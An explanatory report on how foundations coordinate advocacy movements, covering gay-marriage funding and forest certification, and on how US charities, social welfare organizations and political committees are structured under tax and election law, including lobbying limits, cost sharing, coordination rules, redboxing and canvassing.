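The collaborative could support only 501(c)(3) organizations, so it timed its grants around that restriction. It aimed to fund public education in states where a vote was likely but still some way off. As the vote approached, its grants would wind down, and 501(c)(4) organizations and other sources would fund the final campaign. No one had to tell a state group when to switch from education to campaigning, because it could see which kind of money was available.

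If no organization does a necessary job, a funder can create an organization to do it. The Haas Fund did this when it paid for Freedom to Marry. Tim Gill set up the Gill Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), because most gay-rights organizations could do little election work. After New York's Senate voted down a marriage bill in 2009, Gill Action's donors and staff led a new group called Fight Back New York. According to Solomon, it spent $800,000 campaigning against senators of both parties who had voted no, and unseated three of them. The bill passed in 2011. Solomon calls the effort "a definitive game-changer," and it may have been, since the threat to other senators was credible after three losses. But Governor Andrew Cuomo had also made the bill a priority, and 58% of New Yorkers supported it.

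Funders can also attach conditions to their money. A matching grant gives the recipient a reason to find other donors, though it may not find them, as happened with the Haas Fund's first offer. A funder can also ask for a joint plan before it pays. At the Denver meeting in 2005, Gill couldn't tell the ACLU or the Human Rights Campaign what to do, but as a major donor he could make it hard for them to leave without agreeing. Such pressure works best on groups that need the money. Chad Griffin had other donors, so Gill's disapproval of his federal lawsuit made little difference.

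### The case of forest certification

The marriage funders mostly worked with groups that were willing to meet, but foundations can also build roles around groups that would find it hard to do so. In *How Foundations Shape Social Movements*, a 2007 article in *Social Problems*, the sociologist Tim Bartley argued that foundations had helped build a field of organizations around forest certification, in which inspectors check that a forest meets environmental and social standards so that its wood can carry a label. Protest groups raised demand for the label, and more moderate groups ran the scheme.

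Combining protest with certification might work because each group makes the other's work more valuable, even if they dislike each other. A shop that protesters attack for selling wood from ancient forests can agree to sell labeled wood instead. Without a label, it could only promise to do better, and the protesters would have little reason to believe it. But if nobody is protesting, the shop has little reason to pay extra for labeled wood.

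A short history by the Rockefeller Brothers Fund shows how one foundation assigned roles to groups promoting certified wood. From 1994 the fund addressed supply by supporting the Forest Stewardship Council, which accredited certifiers and developed standards. To increase demand, the fund and the MacArthur Foundation helped create a buyers' group for companies in 1997. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a large environmental group, received grants to bring other national conservation organizations on board. The fund also supported two other environmental groups to educate grassroots forest activists, who, it thought, "might otherwise have been hostile."

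The fund credits this market-based approach with changing the industry and does not mention protests against companies. Bartley's earlier work suggests that this omission is important. *Certifying Forests and Factories* (Bartley 2003) compared certification of forest products with certification of clothing factories and named movement campaigns against companies as one of two types of cause. A foundation trying to win over companies may prefer not to publicize how much it gained from protests against them. It may not even have to pay the protesters, as long as it builds something that companies can turn to when protests begin.

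Foundations clearly paid for important parts of the scheme, but how much credit they deserve for the result is less certain, because a single case can't show what protesters and certifiers would have built without them. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund reports that the council has now certified a quarter of the world's working forests and that other systems cover another quarter. Those figures measure how widely owners adopted certification and don't show how much forest it saved.

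### The case for and against orchestration

The best evidence for funder orchestration is a judgment by Soskis, who found little sign that the gay-rights groups would have united so formally in 2005 without pressure from funders. He thinks they might still have come together as they worked on the campaign, but later and more loosely, with more chances to back out. He may be giving the funders a little too much credit, since accounts differ on who started the 2005 talks.

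One risk of a hub is that if 30 organizations rely on its message and the message is wrong, they will all be wrong together. Defenders of hubs can answer that the marriage groups made the same mistake without a hub. Those groups kept arguing about rights through years of defeats, until shared research corrected the mistake.

A hub can also misjudge what is possible, as the leading gay-rights groups did in Hawaii. In 1990, three couples there wanted to challenge the state's refusal to let them marry, but both the ACLU and Lambda Legal turned them down. The couples found a local lawyer who took the case for half his usual fee, and they raised the money from small donors nearby. In 1993 the state's highest court ruled in their favor, and marriage became a national issue. Wolfson, who later ran the hub, had argued for taking the case while he was at Lambda, and by one account Lambda fired him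 over it before taking him back.

The Hawaii case suggests that a hub does less damage if it can't stop others from acting without its approval. But those who act on their own can hurt everyone else. By 2000, 30 states had passed laws against recognizing same-sex marriages. In 2004 San Francisco's mayor, Gavin Newsom, began issuing marriage licenses to same-sex couples in defiance of state law, and public support for same-sex marriage fell. It is hard to tell in advance whether an outsider has seen an opportunity the hub missed or is about to cause a backlash.

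Funders may also replace the members' priorities with their own. Bridgespan's *Marriage Equality*, a case study based partly on interviews with Wolfson and a senior official at the Haas Fund, praises funders for getting the movement's leaders to narrow their goal from equal protection to marriage. But some gay activists had cared more about safety and discrimination at work, and others had rejected marriage as a patriarchal institution. To them, this could look like rich people choosing the agenda. *Foundations of feminism* (2007) argues that foundations also helped divide American women's advocacy into separate groups, such as battered women and lesbians, with ever narrower demands, which made it harder for women to unite.

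Funders don't always invent the priorities they support, though. Wolfson had been arguing for marriage since his law school thesis in 1983, long before a foundation asked for his advice. An organization that one funder turns down can also try another, but pooling weakens this protection. Suppose a group with an unfashionable idea has a 20% chance with each of 14 funders. If the funders decide independently, the chance that at least one says yes is about 96%. If they all follow the same advice, it is 20%. Real funders are somewhere in between, but the learning that makes a pool useful also makes its members more likely to turn down the same people.

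Another common complaint is that foundation money makes movements moderate. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund's grants for educating hostile activists can be read this way, since a grant can keep activists quiet as well as inform them. Bartley's study is some evidence against the complaint, because in the field he describes, protest remained useful and the protesters did not have to become certifiers. Gill and his allies, by contrast, pushed for more aggressive politics than the national groups wanted. In 2006, the Gill Action Fund's first election season, 50 of the 70 candidates it targeted lost, although it was a good year for Democrats generally. But a donor can be combative in elections and still prefer a moderate goal, and many gay activists considered marriage a moderate goal.

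Organizations that rely on a few funders are also vulnerable when those funders change their minds. After 2010 the Civil Marriage Collaborative halved the number of states it supported, which was probably sensible for the national campaign but hard on groups in the states it dropped. In Massachusetts, the problem was that money came late. One activist recalled that donors gave only "take this and go away" money before the court victory, and that donations poured in afterward. The groups that did the early work had to rely heavily on volunteers.

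Long-term grants with few conditions would make organizations less dependent on funders. Ric Weiland, an early Microsoft employee, left nearly $68 million to a foundation in 2008, with 70% of it for ten leading gay-rights organizations, or nearly $5 million each on average. Activists said the money helped them get through the recession without losing many staff. But an organization that can spend its money as it likes can also refuse the role a funder has in mind, so funders who want to direct a movement have a reason not to give this way.

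## Paired charities, social welfare organizations and political committees

Independent groups may change their minds about the roles funders assign them. Leaders who want to control several roles themselves can set up more than one organization and run them together. They have another reason to do so in the United States, where no single kind of organization can offer donors a tax deduction, lobby without limit and spend freely on elections.

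Many groups therefore split into three. The charity does research, public education and often litigation, the 501(c)(4) does most of the lobbying, and a political committee works on elections. In the 1990s a lawyer for Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, gave ethics investigators a list of 26 such sets of affiliates, each sharing an address and including the Sierra Club's, according to Thomas and Kindell's Internal Revenue Service (IRS) training text, *Affiliations Among Political, Lobbying and Educational Organizations*. Newer examples in the law professor Lloyd Mayer's *Nonprofit Corporations & Politics* (2024) include Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group with a charity, a 501(c)(4) and a super PAC, and the National Association of Realtors, which has eight tax-exempt affiliates. Some AI safety groups now use the same structure.

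Each new organization needs its own board, bank account and tax returns. *The Connection*, a guide for advocacy groups by the lawyers Schadler and Ratliff (2024), says a separate 501(c)(4) may not be worth the trouble for one lobbying campaign but has clear advantages for a group that expects to lobby for years.

### What a gift can pay for in each organization

Suppose a donor is willing to spend $65,000 after tax, and each dollar she deducts saves her 35 cents. She can give a charity $100,000, because the deduction saves her $35,000. She can't deduct a gift to a social welfare organization or a political committee, so she could give either one $65,000.

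| | Charity | Social welfare organization | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift she can afford | $100,000 | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| Lobbying | A limited share | All of it | A little |
| Supporting or opposing candidates | None | Some, if it is not the primary activity | All of it, but not in coordination with candidates |
| Her name made public | Generally no | Generally no | Yes |

The leaders of a family of organizations do best to spend the charity's money on everything a charity may do and save the other groups' scarcer money for work a charity may not do. A 501(c)(4) may give the charity any amount, but money the charity gives to the 501(c)(4) may pay only for work the charity could do itself.

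A 501(c)(4) may also give unlimited sums to a super PAC. In an *Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), Campaign Legal Center and CREW, two groups that want more disclosure of political money, object that this hides donors. The super PAC must name the 501(c)(4) as a contributor, but the 501(c)(4) doesn't have to name the people who gave it the money.

A family of organizations that wants to give money directly to candidates also needs a traditional political action committee (PAC). The PAC may accept only $5,000 a year from each person and nothing from the 501(c)(4)'s own treasury, though the 501(c)(4) may pay the PAC's office and fundraising costs. Schadler and Ratliff's imaginary environmental group ends up with five organizations. A 501(c)(4) also has a tax reason to set up a separate committee. If it spends its own money on elections, it owes tax on either that spending or its investment income,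 whichever is smaller.

A charity may set up a 501(c)(4), which may then set up a political committee, but the charity may not set up a political committee itself. Its officials can do so as private individuals, without using the charity's money, staff, mailing list or name. If a charity's subsidiary runs a PAC, the IRS may attribute the PAC's activity to the charity. Tax Notes' *Operation of PAC by Nonprofit's Sub Is Campaign Intervention* covers a ruling in which the IRS did this to a charity that ran a health care system. Schadler and Ratliff discuss what appears to be the same ruling, from 2020, and report that it puzzled many lawyers. They point out that the subsidiary was a for-profit company, which makes the case different from the usual charity with a 501(c)(4).

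### How much a charity may lobby

A charity may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities, and nobody can say exactly how much is substantial. Since 1976 most public charities have been able to choose a numerical limit instead, under section 501(h) of the tax code. The formula is in the U.S. Code's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code*. In a given year, a charity may spend on lobbying:

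- 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes
- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of everything above that, up to a total allowance of $1 million

A charity that spends $2 million may therefore use $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000 for lobbying. It may spend no more than a quarter of that, $62,500, on grassroots lobbying, which tries to influence legislation through public opinion. Talking to legislators and their staff is direct lobbying.

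The $2 million charity can use 12.5% of its spending for lobbying, but larger charities get a smaller share. The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million. A charity that spends $100 million can therefore use only 1% for lobbying, so large charities have the most to gain from a 501(c)(4).

Under the formula alone, a charity could also raise its lobbying limit by splitting into several charities. Four charities that each spent $500,000 could spend a total of $400,000 of it on lobbying, compared with $250,000 for a single charity that spent $2 million. To prevent this, the law counts charities as one if one of them can control another's decisions on legislation.

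A charity that goes over its limits pays a 25% tax on the excess. If the $2 million charity spent $300,000 on lobbying, including $100,000 on grassroots lobbying, it would be $50,000 over its total allowance and $37,500 over its grassroots allowance. It would owe 25% of the larger figure, or $12,500. A charity that normally spends more than 150% of either allowance loses its tax exemption.

If a charity hasn't chosen the numerical limit and the IRS decides it has lobbied too much, the IRS can revoke its exemption and charge it 5% of what it spent on lobbying that year. Managers who agreed to the spending, knowing the charity would probably lose its exemption as a result, can owe another 5% themselves.

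The law defines lobbying narrowly. A charity may publish nonpartisan research on a bill, or give technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing, without using any of its lobbying allowance. The definition covers work on ballot measures but not lawsuits or most agency rules. A family of organizations can therefore leave its litigation and much of its work with regulators to the charity, whose donors can deduct their gifts.

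### Boards, staff and shared costs

Joseph's advice about separate meetings and minutes is fairly easy to follow. Schadler and Ratliff describe directors who meet in the morning as the 501(c)(4)'s board, adjourn, and then meet again as the charity's board. They see little risk in identical boards if the 501(c)(4) only lobbies. If it also works on elections, they want at least some of the charity's directors, and ideally most, to stay off the 501(c)(4)'s board. The IRS has accepted closer ties. Thomas and Kindell cite a 1973 case in which the court noted that the ACLU and its charity had the same directors and officers.

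Affiliates usually share a name that donors recognize, but their separate boards can come to disagree. Schadler and Ratliff suggest that the organization that owns the name license it to the other under a written agreement, in case the other's board later changes its mission. Such an agreement might have prevented the quarrel between the NAACP and its Legal Defense Fund over the initials.

The charity can employ all the staff of the related organizations, provided the 501(c)(4) pays its full share. Suppose the executive director costs $120,000 a year and spends 25% of her time on the 501(c)(4), while the field director costs $80,000 and spends 30% of his. The 501(c)(4) owes $30,000 for her and $24,000 for him, or 27% of their combined salaries. If the organizations split $50,000 in rent the same way, it owes another $13,500. The organizations should put the method in a written cost-sharing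 agreement and follow it. Schadler and Ratliff recommend settling up within 30 to 60 days. They also advise the 501(c)(4) to overpay if in doubt, since the excess is a lawful gift to the charity and an underpayment could lead the charity to lose its exemption.

Time sheets are the evidence for these percentages. Schadler and Ratliff's model sheet has separate codes for activities including direct lobbying, grassroots lobbying, voter education and federal election work. Employees who always divide their time the same way may be able to document the split and stop filling in time sheets, but those whose projects change should continue to fill them in.

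Lawyers disagree about whether a charity may sell its employees' time for election work, even at full price. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Affiliated Organizations* describes an aggressive view, that the charity may sell its affiliate any service at a fair price, and a conservative one, that it shouldn't sell a service it could not perform for itself. Cautious groups can have the 501(c)(4) hire the same person separately for those hours, which adds paperwork and sometimes payroll tax. Employees may also care which organization employs them, since charity workers can generally get federal student loans forgiven and 501(c)(4) workers generally can't.

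The charity also has to charge its affiliate for using its mailing list. If it normally rents the list to outsiders for $75 per thousand names, the affiliate would pay $3,750 to write to 50,000 people. A charity that rents its list to one political committee also has to offer it to any others that ask.

In 2009 the IRS ruled that a charity had distributed candidate endorsements that appeared on its website, even though its 501(c)(4) had paid for the pages containing them under a cost-sharing agreement. The charity's logo appeared on all of the 501(c)(4)'s pages. In *IRS Articulates New Standards for Nonprofit Websites*, the law firm Caplin & Drysdale called the IRS's analysis troubling. Schadler and Ratliff now consider separate sites the safest choice for a family of organizations that endorses candidates. They prefer that the 501(c)(4) own any shared social media account and post the charity's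 material there, because a 501(c)(4) may publish anything a charity may.

### Grants from charities and private foundations

A controlled grant is one of two ways a charity can give money to its 501(c)(4). It pays for a particular project that involves no lobbying, such as a study of chemical releases in five cities and a conference to discuss it. The two organizations sign an agreement that sets out a budget, the permitted uses and the required reports. The grant then does not count against the charity's lobbying allowance. It cannot cover the affiliate's general overhead or fundraising.

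The charity can also pay for the affiliate's lobbying, but the grant counts against the charity's own lobbying limits. Schadler and Ratliff describe a $25,000 grant for both kinds of lobbying. If the agreement lets the affiliate use no more than $5,000 for grassroots lobbying and requires proof, the charity counts $5,000 as grassroots lobbying and $20,000 as direct lobbying. Without those terms, it must count the full $25,000 as grassroots lobbying, assuming the affiliate spends at least that much on it. For the $2 million charity, that would raise the grant's share of its grassroots allowance from 8% to 40%.

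With careful agreements, that charity could give the affiliate its whole $250,000 allowance every year and do no lobbying itself. But it is never allowed to pay for the affiliate's election work, even with a loan.

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, have stricter rules. They can't choose the 501(h) limit, and Congress taxes their lobbying heavily enough that they avoid it. They can still support charities that lobby. A foundation may give a public charity a general support grant that isn't earmarked for lobbying, and the charity can spend the money on lobbying within its own limits. A foundation may also help pay for a project that includes lobbying if its grant is no larger than the non-lobbying part of the project's budget. For a $200,000 project with $40,000 of lobbying, it could give up to $160,000.

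Foundations can pay for the research or other charitable work of a 501(c)(4). They have to look into the recipient first, restrict in writing how the money can be used, and collect reports on how the recipient spends it. Private foundations generally don't fund 501(c)(4)s, according to Schadler and Ratliff, and the extra work is probably one reason. Foundations can't pay anyone to support or oppose candidates. They can fund nonpartisan voter education, though a grant for a voter registration drive has to meet further conditions.

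### What charity staff may know about election plans

People who work for both a charity and a 501(c)(4) can hardly avoid learning the 501(c)(4)'s election plans. Tax law allows them to know the plans, but it doesn't allow anyone to use the charity to help carry them out. Thomas and Kindell accept that having officials in common does not prove that the organizations coordinated.

Suppose an employee of both organizations knows that the 501(c)(4) will campaign in three congressional districts. She may work on that campaign during the hours the 501(c)(4) pays for. She may not use the campaign plan to decide where the charity registers voters, or time the charity's report to do a candidate the most harm. The charity must choose where to register voters by nonpartisan criteria, and it generally may not use the affiliate's data on which candidates people prefer. A cautious charity would have someone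 who has not seen the election plan choose the places and dates.

The two organizations can still work on the same issue. In one of Schadler and Ratliff's examples, a charity has spent two years teaching the public about clean energy when its 501(c)(4) starts endorsing candidates based on their energy records. Schadler and Ratliff think this is acceptable if the charity has its own reasons for the program and the 501(c)(4) doesn't reuse the charity's slogans. A charity that took up energy a month before the election would find it harder to justify its program.

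A director who sits on both boards may discuss the campaign at the 501(c)(4)'s meeting. If the charity's minutes record the same discussion, they become evidence that the charity was directing election work. Thomas and Kindell admit that the IRS would find such direction difficult to prove without documents or a reliable insider. The rule is therefore weaker than it seems, since careful people can keep their plans out of the minutes.

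### A charity the IRS refused to recognize

In *Determination Letter 201408030*, released in February 2014, the IRS refused charitable status to a social justice group that was closely tied to a 501(c)(4). The group's plans included research, education, grants and community organizing. Wagenmaker Law's *The Details Matter* lists six things the group did wrong.

Three of them involved lobbying. The applicant gave its research to the 501(c)(4) to help it influence legislatures, listed influencing legislators as a goal in its work plan, and held some educational activities close to legislative action on the same issues. The 501(c)(4) also appointed most of the applicant's board. The two shared offices, staff and equipment without making clear which organization was doing what. Finally, the applicant sponsored the 501(c)(4)'s projects and gave it grants for work outside the applicant's own charitable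 purposes.

Some of these practices are lawful by themselves. According to Thomas and Kindell, a 501(c)(4) may control a charity, and many families of organizations share offices. The grants were probably the most serious problem because they used charitable money for work that wasn't charitable. Without clear records, the applicant also couldn't show that the affiliate was paying its share of the costs. Wagenmaker Law advises related organizations to strictly separate their goals, functions and activities. This is safe advice, but organizations with strictly separate goals would have little reason to affiliate.

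*Informative, Strange PLR* discusses another refusal, in which the applicant planned to share staff and equipment with a 501(c)(4) but sent the IRS no resource-sharing agreement. The IRS turned the applicant down for giving too little information about its activities. Letters like these apply only to the organization that asked, so other groups can learn from them but can't rely on them in court.

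### Why the IRS cannot simply forbid the arrangement

The constitutional basis for these families of organizations comes from *Regan v. Taxation With Representation*, a unanimous 1983 Supreme Court decision. Taxation With Representation worked on federal tax policy through a charity, which published a journal and brought lawsuits, and a 501(c)(4), which lobbied. Its leaders wanted to merge the two into one charity and pay for substantial lobbying with tax-deductible gifts. The IRS refused, and the Court sided with the IRS. Tax Notes published the decision as *Limitations on Lobbying by Tax-Exempt Organization Is Constitutional* (1983).

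Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that a tax deduction works much like a cash grant from the government. Congress had declined to subsidize the organization's lobbying but still allowed it, and the First Amendment does not entitle anyone to a subsidy. The organization also complained that veterans' groups could lobby with deductible gifts, but Rehnquist thought Congress could reasonably choose to reward veterans. He added that the organization could again split into a charity and a lobbying group, as long as the charity did not subsidize the lobbying.

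Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result, but only because a charity could still lobby through a 501(c)(4) affiliate. In a concurrence that two other justices joined, he wrote that the limit on charities would be unconstitutional without that option, because a charity that lobbied substantially would lose its tax benefits for all its other work too. If the IRS tried to limit a charity's control over its affiliate's lobbying, he warned, "the First Amendment problems would be insurmountable."

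A concurrence does not bind other courts, but Mayer notes that later Supreme Court majorities endorsed Blackmun's reasoning. Justice Antonin Scalia rejected it in a 2013 dissent, which Justice Clarence Thomas joined. Blackmun was writing about lobbying, so his opinion gives more direct protection to an affiliate that lobbies than to one that also works on elections.

### Mayer's comparison with election law

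Mayer noticed that American tax law and election law treat cooperation very differently. If a group pays for an advertisement it worked out with a candidate, election law usually counts the cost as a contribution to the candidate, even if the candidate doesn't control the group. Whether it counts depends on their dealings as well as the message. But if a charity plans its work with a 501(c)(4) that has the same directors and staff, tax law still doesn't attribute the 501(c)(4)'s lobbying and campaigning to the charity, provided the two divide their costs properly.

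The election rule clearly exists to stop a donor who has already given a candidate the legal maximum from also paying the candidate's bills. Whether the tax rule makes sense depends on why Congress keeps charities out of politics, and Mayer considers two possible reasons.

Congress may only have wanted to stop people from deducting what they spend on politics. Tax law generally denies that deduction to everyone, and donors could get around the rule if charities were free to lobby and campaign. If that was its only purpose, separate accounts are enough, because they keep deductible gifts in the charity no matter who sits on the other organization's board.

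Congress may instead have thought that politics is bad for charities. Some scholars argue that it distracts managers from their mission, makes them harder to oversee and reduces the good feeling donors get from giving. On this view, separate accounts don't solve the problem, because the charity still shares its leaders and often its name with a political affiliate. The charity's educational campaigns can also prepare the public for the affiliate's lobbying. Congress would then have a reason to treat the affiliate's political work as the charity's own.

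The historical record supports both readings and doesn't show which is right. When Congress limited lobbying in 1934, some members worried mainly about groups that lobbied for private interests, while others seem to have thought that lobbying was somehow uncharitable. Senator Lyndon Johnson added the ban on supporting or opposing candidates on the Senate floor in 1954, without formal explanation. IRS officials later listed four theories of his motives and concluded, "Perhaps all four are true; nothing is certain." Mayer doesn't choose between the two reasons here, although he cites his own earlier article among those that rely mainly on the first. He adds that Congress could act on the second only if the Supreme Court abandoned Blackmun's reasoning.

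The second reason also has less evidence behind it. Brian Galle, a legal scholar who favors limits on charities' political work, acknowledged that some of the harms he describes have little or no empirical support. And a rule that applied only to close affiliates would miss much of the cooperation between groups. A charity's report on air pollution helps an unrelated lobbying group as much as it helps an affiliate. Leaders could also avoid the rule by cutting their formal ties and coordinating through coalition tables or shared plans. They would lose some control, and the charity would no longer share its leaders with a political group, but the amount of political work might not fall.

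### Proposals and enforcement through 2026

Officials have argued more about how much election work a 501(c)(4) may do than about its ties to a charity. The statute requires a 501(c)(4) to operate "exclusively" for social welfare, but the Treasury's regulation requires only that it do so "primarily." Many lawyers have taken this to allow election work that makes up less than half of the organization's activity.

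In late 2013 the IRS proposed rules that would have defined "candidate-related political activity" and covered more kinds of communication. The timing was bad because conservative groups had recently accused the agency of targeting them. By August 2014 the agency had received more than 150,000 comments, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2014). The IRS never finished the rules, and in December 2015 Congress began using its annual spending laws to stop the agency from writing new ones.

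In August 2023 the House Ways and Means Committee asked the public whether charities and 501(c)(4)s were breaking the existing limits and whether the IRS should update its guidance. It also asked about the ties between charities, 501(c)(4)s and super PACs. It received about a dozen responses, including one from a group of scholars that included Mayer, and a subcommittee held a hearing that December. The Institute for Free Speech (2023), which opposes most limits on political spending, replied that the IRS should not regulate more political speech. It argued that the agency's job is to collect taxes, and that reclassifying 501(c)(4)s as political committees would raise hardly any revenue. Other members of Congress have introduced bills to let charities support candidates, but none had passed when Schadler and Ratliff published their guide in 2024.

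The IRS can't do much to screen these organizations in advance. A new 501(c)(4) has to notify the agency within 60 days of forming but doesn't need its approval. Even a group that applies for approval may later act differently from what it told the agency. Freedom Path applied in 2011 and told the IRS it would spend nothing on influencing elections. According to Campaign Legal Center and CREW, which rely on the IRS's court filings, $782,000 of the group's $930,000 in direct spending in 2012, about 84%, went to advertisements and mailings that supported Senator Orrin Hatch or opposed his challenger.

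Freedom Path later sued the IRS. In 2025 a federal district court in Washington ruled that the agency's test for campaign activity, based on all the facts and circumstances, was unconstitutionally vague as applied to the group's communications. The court asked for clearer standards on what counts as campaign activity and how much of it a 501(c)(4) may do.

Freedom Path's suggestions included a 49% limit on campaign activity, counting only messages that expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat. That definition lowers its own 2012 figure from 84% to 39%, which is under the limit. The IRS proposed that campaign activity be "no substantial part" of a 501(c)(4)'s work. In March 2026, Campaign Legal Center and CREW urged the court to allow none at all, arguing that "exclusively" ordinarily means "solely." Both groups advocate for disclosure, but the court itself had remarked in 2025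 that the wording suggests such a ban.

If the courts agreed with them, the 501(c)(4) in each family could still lobby without limit but would have to leave all election work to a political committee. It presumably could no longer give money to a super PAC either, so donors who wanted to fund election work would have to give to the committee under their own names. Families that already have a super PAC could keep much the same division of labor but would probably lose some donors who value their privacy.

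## Legal limits on coordination between separate organizations

Organizations that share no directors, staff or money can skip most of the paperwork that paired organizations need. American law generally lets them plan advocacy together without registering the agreement or asking permission. They can agree on a bill to support, decide who will lobby which senator and who will sue, and pick a day for a march. The First Amendment protects their right to associate as well as their right to speak. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court relied on the right to associate to stop a hostile state government from obtaining the names of the NAACP's members.

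Each group in a coalition has to obey the tax rules for its own kind of organization. A charity can help plan the coalition's lobbying, within its limits, but should leave the room when the others discuss how to defeat a senator. Other limits apply to elections, economic boycotts and lobbying reports. A lawsuit can also force groups to hand over their plans, even if the plans were legal.

### Contact with candidates

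Election law restricts cooperation much more than tax law does, as Mayer noted. An outside group may spend without limit if it spends independently, as the Supreme Court repeated in June 2026, but spending it plans with a candidate usually counts as a contribution. Super PACs and incorporated 501(c)(4)s may not contribute to federal candidates, and a traditional PAC can usually give a candidate only $5,000 per election.

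The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these rules, has a three-part test for advertisements and other messages. The regulation, which appears in eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?*, counts a message as coordinated only if it meets all three parts:

- Payment: someone other than the candidate or party pays for at least some of it.
- Content: the message urges people to elect or defeat a candidate, or can't reasonably mean anything else. Reusing the campaign's own material also counts, and so does a broadcast, cable or satellite ad that names a candidate to the relevant voters shortly before an election. So does any public advertising that names a House or Senate candidate in their own state or district within 90 days of a primary or general election. (For presidential candidates, the period starts 120 days before a state's primary and runs through the general election.)
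- Conduct: the candidate or party asked for the message, took part in decisions about it, or discussed campaign plans that mattered to it. A vendor or former campaign worker can also provide the link by passing on such information within 120 days of working for the campaign.

The two sides need not have agreed on anything. A single conversation can be enough.

Suppose a senator won her primary in March 2026 and was running in the general election on November 3. An environmental group wanted to run a television ad thanking her for supporting a climate bill, without mentioning the election. In July, the ad would not have met the content part of the test, so the group could have asked her campaign when to run it. From August 5, 90 days before the election, the ad would have met the content part, and asking the campaign the same question could have made the ad an illegal contribution.

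This is difficult for lobbyists because many of the legislators they meet are also candidates. The regulation lets a candidate answer questions about legislation as long as the answer doesn't include campaign plans or needs. A lobbyist may ask how a senator will vote but shouldn't ask whether she would like more advertising in Denver. HCAN's members spoke with House aides every morning before the vote in November 2009, a year before the next general election. They would have had to be much more careful in October 2010 if they had also been advertising about the same legislators.

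The test does not cover contact among outside groups. Two super PACs, or a super PAC and a 501(c)(4), may divide up the states, share polls, or agree that one will praise a candidate while the other attacks her opponent. But someone at their meeting might have information from a campaign. If a pollster who worked for the candidate last month uses what he learned there to choose a group's audience, that group risks breaking the coordination rules even though no candidate attended the meeting.

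Groups can protect themselves with a firewall, which keeps the people who work on their ads from exchanging information with those who serve the campaign. They must describe the firewall in a written policy and give the policy to everyone it affects. The firewall stops protecting them if specific evidence shows that the information was exchanged anyway.

### Signals that anyone can read

Candidates have found that they can simply publish what they want from outside groups. This is called redboxing because some campaigns put the message in a red box on their websites. It resembles the tacit coordination through which advocacy groups find their niches, except that the signal is deliberate.

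NOTUS's *Democrats Embrace ‘Redboxing’ Loophole in Hot Congressional Races* found more than a dozen Democratic candidates redboxing in the closest races of 2026, along with at least one Republican and both parties' committees. James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, asked on his website for messages about capping insulin costs, Canadian prescription drugs and "puppet politicians." Lone Star Rising PAC, a super PAC, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on an ad covering all three. Maura Sullivan, a House candidate in New Hampshire, wanted ads to name her within five seconds. One super PAC's ad named her after 11 seconds but repeated several of her other suggestions.

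Different parts of the conduct test suggest different answers about whether this is legal. Using information from a public source doesn't count as material involvement or substantial discussion, and vendors and former employees may use it too. But the regulation has no such exception for a candidate's request or suggestion, and a page of instructions on what ads should say looks a lot like a request. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits, makes roughly this argument. The FEC has nevertheless decided that posts available to a general audience aren't illegal coordination, and commissioners from both parties dismissed a complaint about social media posts as recently as 2022.

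Campaign Legal Center's *Voters Need to Know that "Redboxing" Remains a Widespread Problem* summarizes an Election Law Journal article that found more than 200 federal candidates used redboxing in 2022. Super PACs often spent hundreds of times more on these candidates than on those who didn't use it. That comparison can't show how well redboxing works, because candidates in close races have the most reason to post instructions and would attract more money anyway. The Texas ad is better evidence that super PACs read the instructions, though the PAC also bought time in Dallas and Houston, which Talarico hadn't listed as most important.

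### Knocking on doors with the candidate's help

Since 2024, outside groups have been able to plan paid door-knocking with a campaign. Texas Majority PAC, a state committee that supports Democrats, told the FEC that it wanted to hire vendors to visit voters, hand out literature and read from a script. It planned to consult federal candidates and would learn their private plans. In *Advisory Opinion 2024-01* (2024), the FEC allowed this by combining two rules.

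To meet the content part of the three-part test, a message usually has to be a "public communication," a category that covers broadcasting, newspapers, mass mailings, phone banks and other general advertising. The FEC reasoned that advertisers generally pay to reach an audience that someone else has gathered, such as a newspaper's readers. Texas Majority PAC would choose which voters to contact, and its canvassers would talk to them face to face, so the canvass did not meet the content part of the test.

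A second rule treats other coordinated spending as a contribution, but the FEC applies it only to spending that doesn't pay for communications. The FEC decided that canvassing literature and scripts were communications for this purpose. Canvassing was also too personal to count as public advertising under the first rule, so neither rule covered it. This follows the wording of the two regulations, but it is hard to believe that Congress wanted this gap, because the statute treats coordinated expenditures in general as contributions.

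Other groups may rely on the opinion only if their plans match Texas Majority PAC's in every way that matters. The PAC was not going to reuse campaign materials, and its canvassers would only deliver the message and record voters' answers. A group that also drives people to the polls can't assume that the opinion covers the driving. Giving voters' answers to a candidate for less than their market value would be a contribution.

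Within days of the FEC's opinion, Trister, Ross, Schadler & Gold's *New FEC Advisory Opinion Enables “Coordinated” Canvassing* (2024) told clients that canvassers could even ask people to vote for the candidate who had helped plan the visits. According to Campaign Legal Center's *New Lawsuit Challenges Illegal FEC Opinion That Greenlights Coordinated Spending on Canvassing*, which makes the case for the center's own lawsuit, Elon Musk's America PAC reportedly spent hundreds of millions of dollars supporting Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election, including large sums on coordinated canvassing. It also says that Turning Point Action, a 501(c)(4), reported none of its door-knocking operation, which cost more than $100 million, to the FEC. In the complaint, Campaign Legal Center (2026) argues that because the FEC admitted the payments were "expenditures", it had to treat them as contributions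 once a group coordinated them with a candidate.

The opinion allows outside groups to coordinate field work with a candidate, which they previously had to do alone. But if a super PAC runs both a canvass and television ads, its canvassing staff may now know where the candidate is short of money, and if they tell the people buying the ads, the ads may become coordinated. The safest arrangement is for one organization to knock on doors and another to advertise, with no campaign information passing between them.

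### Political parties after NRSC v. FEC

On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court removed the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. Two Republican campaign committees brought the case in 2022, together with Representative Steve Chabot and J.D. Vance, who was then running for the Senate. According to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination between Political Parties* (2026), the vote was six to three.

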